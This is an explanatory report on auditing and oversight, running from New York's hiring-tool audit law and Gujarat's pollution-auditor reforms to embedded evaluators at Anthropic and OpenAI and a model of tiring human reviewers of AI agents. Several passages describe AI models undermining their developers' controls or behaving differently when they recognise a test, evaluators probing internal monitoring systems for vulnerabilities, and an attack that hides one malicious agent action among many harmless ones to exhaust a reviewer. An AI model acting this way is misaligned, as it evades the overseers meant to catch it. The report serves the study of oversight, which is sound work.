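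American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 can publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though someone might sue under another one. The law relies on publicity. Applicants are supposed to avoid companies with biased tools, which should give employers and vendors a reason to improve them.

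The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 for each of 365 days. They also note that the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job advertisement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints.

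### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits from 391 employers. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

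The law makes it impossible to know whether about 95 percent of these employers were breaking it. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different legal duties, depending on how much their recruiters rely on it. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets the definition, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

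An employer that has posted nothing may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law does not apply. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit it prefers to keep private. Only some of these employers are breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". They could count the employers that had published an audit but couldn't work out how many were required to.

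When Wright and colleagues contacted employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. This complies with the law and may protect applicants, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from ignoring the law. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

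Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. A low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant sue or prompt a federal investigation. Like Chan's loan officers, an employer may be better off not knowing what an explanation or an audit would reveal. An employer that already knows can still decline to publish the results, and several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then not posted it.

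Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. The employers that published their results may have had unusually fair tools, or they may have published because their results were good.

### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 116 audits, published in 44 reports between July 2023 and early November 2024. These covered only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. In this larger collection, 53 percent of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

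Many of the ratios could be wrong because applicants often don't state their race or sex. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants. Suppose that 25 more women had applied in the example above without stating their sex. If the tool had rejected all 25, the women's selection rate would be 40/125, or 0.32, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.64. If the tool had advanced all 25, the women's rate would be 65/125, or 0.52, slightly higher than the men's.

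Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing information. In the worst case, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but this is unrealistic because everyone with missing information would have to belong to the same group. If these applicants instead had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, 28 percent of the ratios could still have been below 0.8.

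Some audits did not use data from the employer's own applicants. An auditor may use data pooled from several employers, or invented test data if there are too few real applicants. In at least one audit, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the results could not show how the tool treated real people. Comparing scores with the median can also hide a difference between men and women among the top scorers. If half of the men and half of the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top ten applicants and nine of them are men.

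The auditors' independence is doubtful too. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. The law requires auditors to have no financial stake in the employer or the tool, but it does not clearly define what else independence involves. In some early cases, another department of the employer did the audit. Many interviewees audited companies they already worked with, and some also sold those companies advice. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

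Some of the auditors defended working closely with clients. One said a client had to improve its record-keeping before a good audit was possible. This reasonably supports advising clients, but it is less clear why the same firm should then judge the result. Auditors also had to persuade vendors to hand over data, and confidentiality agreements sometimes prevented this. One interviewee said an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of data that gave "stellar results".

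### The city found one problem and the state found seventeen

The New York State Comptroller, who reviews the work of public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. City officials had reviewed published audits from 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same audits.

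The city relied on complaints, but many probably never reached the right office. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline about automated hiring tools, 75 percent went to the wrong place. The department also did not use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office when it reviewed the audits. New York thus required employers to hire auditors but did not ensure that anyone competent would check the auditors' reports.

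The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to direct complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advise employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. Their firm sells these audits, and DLA Piper, a law firm, advises employers on the same rules, so both have an interest in employers taking the law seriously.

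Demonstrations could help more than better complaint handling. A rejected applicant usually can't see whether a score outweighed the recruiter's own opinion, so she may not know she has grounds to complain. An official who watches a recruiter use the tool and compares past scores with past decisions is much more likely to find out whether the law applies.

Cunningham and Witt (2026), who reviewed state and local laws in August, report that changes to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. The Act now requires employers to give notice about their use of AI and prohibits them from using it to discriminate in employment decisions. Illinois therefore forbids a possible harm that New York requires employers to measure. A ban gives an employer a stronger reason to fix a biased tool, although someone still has to discover the bias.

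### Auditors who found what their clients wanted

Gujarat has required outside audits of highly polluting industrial plants since 1996. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited in three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator. Auditors needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and they could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could withdraw an auditor's certificate for a false report and could close a plant that did not submit an audit report.

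*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the system was nevertheless "largely corrupted". Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480 at the time) for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported. An auditor who honestly reported bad results risked losing the client to a cheaper, more lenient one. The regulator distrusted the reports so much that it hardly used them.

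To find out how false the reports were, the researchers had independent engineering colleges repeat some of the measurements in unannounced visits, called backchecks. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but 59 percent exceeded it in the backchecks. Auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were just under the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, but only 19 percent of backchecks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

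### Changing who chooses, who pays and who checks

The experiment ran in 2009 and 2010 and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues randomly put about half of them under new rules and left the rest, the control group, under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
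- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges backchecked a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

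The share of readings that falsely showed compliance was about 80 percent lower under the new rules, at roughly 5 percent instead of 29. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39 percent of plants just under the limit for boiler particles, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the change was not simply a result of better auditors joining the scheme. These firms had been able to measure pollution honestly all along, and they did so when honesty no longer lost them clients. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, the reform changed the auditors' intentions more than their knowledge, and a regulator could do that without finding more conscientious people.

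The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package. The parts also depend on one another. An auditor with a higher fee could keep the extra money and still write a false report if nobody checked. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still attract business, despite the backchecks. Reported pollution in the treatment group jumped when accuracy-based pay began at the start of the second year, which is some separate evidence that this part helped. But that comparison was not randomised, and something else may have changed at the same time.

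Plants in the treatment group then reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, independent measurements showed that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

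The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. These plants faced the harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator acted against a plant that exceeded a limit more than tenfold, it issued a closure warning or had the plant's utilities cut off more than 70 percent of the time. It did so less than 10 percent of the time when a plant was less than 50 percent over. Plants slightly over the limit could expect a letter or a citation, so they had less reason to buy new equipment.

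Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions, and that backcheckers might start colluding with auditors if the system ran longer than two years.

The reform did not increase the number of audits. About 70 percent of plants in both groups submitted a report each year, much as before. Gujarat already had a regulator that knew roughly which plants owed an audit and could punish those that failed to deliver one. New York would need something similar before better auditors could make much difference. It could require all employers above a certain size to declare whether they use automated tools, and require those that claim an exemption to explain why.

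### Checking an AI system twice

The easiest part of the reform to copy is the change in who chooses and pays the auditor. A city could collect a fee from every employer that uses a hiring tool and assign auditors from an approved list. This would work even for tools that are hard to evaluate, because auditors would no longer fear losing a client. But auditors may be scarce. Gerchick and colleagues identified only 11 audit organisations in their collection. Assigning auditors at random each year would also waste effort if they needed months to understand a complicated system. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors must first learn a client's business.

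Backchecks are harder to transfer to AI audits. In Gujarat, two teams could sample the same chimney with the same equipment and compare their readings with the same legal limit. AI auditors have no shared procedure. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. If two auditors disagree, then, one may be dishonest, or both may have made defensible choices.

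Even the impact ratio, which is only one rate divided by another, has caused confusion. Under the city's definition it can never exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest one. Yet Gerchick and colleagues found ratios above 1 in 54 percent of the audits, largely because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate. A regulator could specify which groups to include, then give a second auditor the same applicant records and check whether she gets the same ratio. This would catch arithmetic mistakes and data selected to produce a convenient result.

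An auditor of an AI agent might have to judge whether it stayed within what its user wanted when it deleted files or contacted a customer. Two careful people could read the same log and disagree. If a regulator paid auditors for matching a second opinion, as Gujarat paid them for matching the backchecks, an auditor would do best by guessing what a typical colleague would conclude. She would have little reason to report an unusual problem that only she had noticed. Planted errors could help, because whoever planted them knows the right answer.

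The typical backcheck in the treatment group took place ten days after the audit. A factory's boiler changes little in that time, but an AI provider may have updated its model, so the second team would be examining a different system. The company would have to preserve the version that the first auditor saw. It could also give auditors a more cautious configuration than the one its customers use, much as a plant that knows the date of an audit can run its filters that day. Unannounced access to the system customers use would make this harder.

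These difficulties are smaller for narrow questions. An auditor can check whether an agent asked permission before every payment above $1,000, whether the company kept its logs, or whether a stop button worked within ten seconds. A second auditor should get the same answers. A regulator could begin with questions like these and rely on judgement for the rest, as long as it didn't treat a perfect score on them as proof that the agent was safe.

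### When payments attract careful auditors

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how rewarding auditors for every violation they find, in order to make them look harder, can backfire. In the model, careful auditors invest in good methods and catch 60 percent of unsafe AI companies, while careless ones catch none. The government wants careful auditors but can't tell the two apart.

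The trouble comes from companies that adapt to their auditor. A company can see how good its auditor is, and may behave safely only when the auditor is careful. Suppose being careful costs an auditor 1 unit more than being careless, and the government offers a payment of 1.2. The table shows what each kind of auditor gains when companies adapt this way.

| How the government pays | Careful auditor | Careless auditor |
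|---|---|---|
| The same amount to everyone | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| A bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| The same amount to everyone, withdrawn if the auditor missed unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

Under a bounty scheme, a careful auditor pays for good methods but finds no violations, because her presence makes the company behave safely. A careless auditor also earns no bounty but avoids that expense, so auditors learn to be careless and companies go back to being unsafe. Raising the bounty does not help, since nobody collects it. Bova et al. recommend the third scheme, which pays the careful auditor for deterring unsafe behaviour even when she has no violation to report.

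Bounties are more useful when companies are unsafe whoever audits them. A bounty of 2 would then give a careful auditor an average gain of 0.2 (2 × 0.6 − 1). But if her success persuades companies to behave safely whenever a careful auditor is watching, she stops earning bounties. The third scheme, by contrast, is weak when companies are always unsafe. Even careful auditors then miss some unsafe companies and lose their payments, so a payment of 1.2 is too small to attract them.

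The recommended scheme also requires the government to find out what auditors missed. If it discovers only a fraction d of the misses, a careless auditor keeps her payment the rest of the time, so being careful pays better only if the payment multiplied by d is greater than the extra cost of 1. The government would have to discover more than 83 percent of misses if the payment were 1.2. Raising the payment to 5 would lower that threshold to 20 percent, but the government would spend much more on every audit.

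Gujarat's arrangement avoided the problem with bounties by giving auditors a bonus for accurate readings, so an honest report on a clean plant paid as well as an honest report on a dirty one. Backchecks revealed what auditors had missed, so the regulator did not have to wait for environmental damage to expose it. New York has neither accuracy bonuses nor backchecks. The employer pays for the audit, and a careful auditor who finds a low impact ratio may lose the client.

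The model leaves out much that would matter in practice. Companies in it cannot shop for a lenient auditor, though such shopping was the main weakness in Gujarat, and it treats safety as something an auditor either detects or misses. It also assumes 50 AI companies. When Bova et al. reduced this to about ten, payments to auditors helped less, which is discouraging because only a few companies build the most capable systems. Careful auditing can also slow companies whose products pose little risk.

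To withdraw payment when auditors miss problems, a government would need a second team with access to what the first team saw. That team might need only a copy of the applicant records to check a hiring tool, but to check the most capable AI models it would need access to unreleased systems and internal logs, which AI companies have only recently begun to give any outside evaluator.

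## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished AI model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A company's staff may use a model long before the public does, so a model that works against its developer can do harm before anyone outside the company tests it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Apollo Research cites a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which the problem arose much earlier in development than tests of a finished model take place.

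In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. These evaluators are experts who want to find problems, and some have done so before. METR is a nonprofit that tests the most capable AI models. Its *Updates* describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. The main limits on such evaluators are what the company lets them see and publish.

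### Six METR employees at Anthropic

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not its competitors did. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment, workspace and internal tools. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic explains that such evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to employees.

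METR publishes its own results. Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require narrow redactions of sensitive details. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

### Narrower agreements at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and statements quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

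| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks |
| Question | Whether models try to undermine their developer's controls, and whether anyone would notice | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour |
| Access | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests and records of earlier runs |
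| Limits on publication | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm in writing what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and can set its own priorities within the run. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Goodfire will publish some findings, but those researchers are its main audience, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

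NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual evaluators and decides on every request for more access. Mowshowitz agrees that OpenAI has broken with the original pledge but welcomes the choice of assessors, since OpenAI invited them voluntarily.

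The ban on publishing results about internal models seems more serious than the short duration. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, and Apollo Research worries that such models can cause harm before release. The public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question management, but outsiders will not be able to judge the committee's response.

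OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay is reasonable for a weakness in a monitoring system that someone could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding that the company has broken a promise, because readers could not use that finding to attack anything.

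Companies have some reason to be careful about giving outside evaluators access, because an evaluator with secrets from several AI companies is an attractive target. METR says attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models in 2026 and later probed its computer systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

### What METR learned from the private version of a report

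The best evidence of what access can achieve comes from an assessment that began before Anthropic announced the new arrangement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for those eleven weeks.

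METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less and less time to find problems in each one. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR could also read a private version, which was less certain. The central estimate in that version was slightly under two. Anthropic suspected that the true figure was lower, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two.

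Using the private figures, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was not false, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic felt about it, which only someone who could read both versions could notice.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of what it expected from future models. The timing does not prove that METR's work caused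 the statement.

In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's claim of very low risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report, but it had other evidence that the model could not automate research. It also advised readers to use its original review, not the version it updated to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make.

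These reviews are good evidence that METR will publish unwelcome findings, and Anthropic gave it more access afterwards. But in both cases METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and it has not yet had to tell the company that a model is too dangerous to keep using. That would be a much harder test for both sides.

### Evidence the public cannot see

METR estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence is a combined score from many tests of AI ability. Bot Mutiny reports that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The statistical uncertainty range is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

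Brinsa reports that METR's team was not unanimous. The evaluators would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. They attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but considered that estimate very uncertain too. METR also considered internal evidence, including informal polls in which employees said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these answers as weak evidence because a person who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run.

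Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not fully check these uncertain conclusions themselves. In this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. But it could not always describe the missing evidence clearly without revealing it.

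Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. That reason is plausible, because publishing a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help competitors and could add to the risk that METR was studying. But readers of the redacted version cannot tell whether a removed passage would have helped competitors or embarrassed Anthropic.

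The conclusions still led many readers to expect faster progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Those readers were relying on METR's reputation "much more than would be ideal", as METR itself warned. A second team with the same access could check the hidden evidence and report whether it agreed, without publishing Anthropic's secrets. Engineering colleges did similar second checks of factory pollution in Gujarat. METR will have to publish more reports before readers can tell whether the redactions under the October arrangement are narrower in practice.

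### How bank examiners differ

Amodei's essay cites banking as a precedent, since regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic has also compared METR's team to resident bank examiners. Both work inside the organisation, read its records and talk to the people who make decisions, so they can hear about a problem while there is still time to correct it.

Outside evaluators have much less authority than bank examiners. Examiners of American national banks work for a federal agency, and the law allows them to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The agency can order the bank to stop a practice, fine it or remove executives. The bank cannot end the examination. Anthropic could decline METR's requests during the autumn assessment, although Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. If METR found a dangerous model, it could warn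 the public but could not order Anthropic to switch the model off.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar relationships might have to withdraw from an audit.

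Gyges wrote before METR's November reports, which weaken the suspicion that friendship would keep METR from criticising Anthropic. But the reports support the objection about authority, because Anthropic decided how much of the evidence the public saw, even though METR controlled its own conclusions.

Unlike bank examiners, METR can publish its findings. Examiners' reports are confidential by law, so depositors normally cannot read them. But METR has no legal powers, and publicity is almost the only pressure it can apply. Redactions therefore weaken METR more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner, who can still compel the bank to act.

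### Who pays and who can stop the work

Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR has other funding, having raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months before mid-August. Transluce also refuses payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace.

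Anthropic pays Accenture under a different arrangement. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic, when announcing the arrangement, said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate AI. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damaging report could reduce demand for that work.

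An evaluator that refuses a fee avoids the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, who depended on fees from the factories they inspected, but it still depends on companies for access. If it loses its place inside Anthropic, it loses evidence that it cannot get elsewhere, and it may worry that other companies will become less willing to let it in. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and acknowledges that these companies have provided access and free use of their models. For METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed several companies, the participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

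Bank examiners show that taking money from the company under examination need not be a problem if the company cannot withhold it. The agency that supervises national banks gets most of its funding from compulsory fees those banks pay. A bank that receives a harsh report must still pay the fee and admit the examiners.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a comparable obligation. Both have joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not give METR or Transluce a right to continued access. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. An evaluator that finds something alarming late in the pilot may need OpenAI's permission to keep investigating after it ends.

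### Employees as a last resort

Employees can notice things that no evaluator thought to request, and some have recently made their concerns public by leaving. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent but judged current models to be low-risk. Hubinger's estimate supports Coxon's concern about extinction but does not address his charge that the companies are irresponsible.

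David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

The person who writes a company's safety reports is well placed to know what the reports omit. But outsiders cannot test a general complaint about culture the way METR tested "not yet by a factor of 2" against the private figures. Resignation also ends the employee's access. In October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. If many left, the companies might face more pressure, but fewer people inside would look for danger or be willing to explain it to an evaluator.

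An employee who wants to stay needs protection from retaliation. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the Act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who have the power to address it. The Act defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

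These protections have gaps that matter for embedded evaluation. The Act does not list journalists or private evaluators among those an employee can safely report to. It protects employees, so it may not cover a METR evaluator who works at Anthropic but isn't employed there. An engineer outside the safety team who discovers a disabled monitor may not qualify either, although California's general labour law protects people who report illegal conduct to the authorities.

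The European Union's whistleblower directive, which applies to violations of the AI Act, is broader in some respects. It also covers contractors and can protect someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act. But it helps only if the danger involves breaking the law, and AI companies can take serious risks without doing so.

These gaps matter more under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research. Suppose an employee tells an evaluator that a team switched off a monitor during training. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but if the relevant records are missing, OpenAI could also keep the employee's account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions,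 but readers would not learn about the monitor.

### Turning permission into a legal right

A statute could remove several of these weaknesses. It could give approved evaluators a right of access to the records, internal models and employees they need, and prevent a company from ending an assessment because of its findings. A regulator could read the unredacted report and rule on disputed redactions. Compulsory fees paid into a common fund would spare evaluators from negotiating payment with the companies they examine. The law could also protect employees who speak to approved evaluators, and evaluators who report dangers to the authorities.

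Such a law would still be difficult to write. Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement about Accenture that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. If the law gave evaluators a right to "all relevant information", they and the companies could argue at length over what is relevant, but a precise list could be out of date before the next model appears. Legislators would also have to protect trade secrets and security without letting companies use them as an excuse to hide unfavourable results.

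No statute can quickly supply enough qualified evaluators. METR already has small teams working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Strict rules on independence would exclude some of the people who know most about these systems, because many have friends or former colleagues at the companies. The companies can also try to acquire the evaluators. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Fees and training programmes could enlarge the profession, but new evaluators would need years of experience to recognise a subtle fault in an unreleased model.

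A law also cannot make an evaluator willing to deliver bad news. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's supervisors had already identified many of its problems. It had 31 unresolved warnings from them, about three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems quickly. They hesitated even though they were public employees with legal access to the bank and the power to punish it.

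An evaluator of AI companies would have even more room to soften a conclusion. METR's staff thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace was plausible, so a more timid team could have emphasised the lower figure without saying anything false. A law can require evaluators to publish by a certain date, disclose internal disagreements and let a second team examine the evidence. But the evaluators would still have to decide how plainly to state a finding that could cost the company hosting them billions of dollars.

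## Organising review so that people can keep it up

Outside evaluators see only a small part of what AI agents do, so most of the checking falls to the organisations that use them. Managers decide which actions people review, who the reviewers are, how long they work at it and what help they get. Researchers have proposed many ways to make these choices but have tested few of them on people who review agents.

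### A model of a reviewer who tires

A company worried about its agent might send more of the agent's actions to a person for approval. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simple model to show how this can make the company less safe. In the model, an AI gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold go ahead, and a person reviews the rest. A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous actions past the AI but gives the reviewer more to read.

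The reviewer in the model starts out perfect and then gets worse. Let C be the number of actions she can review before she tires, and ℓ the number she has reviewed so far. The probability that she stops a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 stops every dangerous action among the first 25 actions she sees. Her chance of stopping a dangerous action then falls to 60 percent by the 45th action and stays at 20 percent from the 65th onwards.

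Suppose an agent proposes 125 actions, of which ten are dangerous. If the AI refers 25 actions to this reviewer, including eight of the dangerous ones, she stops all eight, and the two it didn't refer get through. If the AI refers all 125, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them, she tires and misses about half of the dangerous ones, so five get through.

Turan ran the model on 125 actions of coding agents, labelled by hand and chosen to include many that are hard to judge.

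| Actions she can review before tiring | Share sent to her at the safest setting | Danger that gets through at that setting | Danger that gets through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even the safest setting sent the reviewer about two thirds of the actions, because the AI was poor at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. These results therefore support reviewing less than everything, but not reviewing very little. The best share to review would probably be much lower in ordinary work, where most actions are harmless and easy to classify.

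An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when a cautious AI refers 88 percent of routine actions to the reviewer, this attack succeeds 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. If the AI refers 26 percent, the reviewer stays alert until the attacker has sent about 100 harmless actions, so the attack takes more work under selective review but is still possible.

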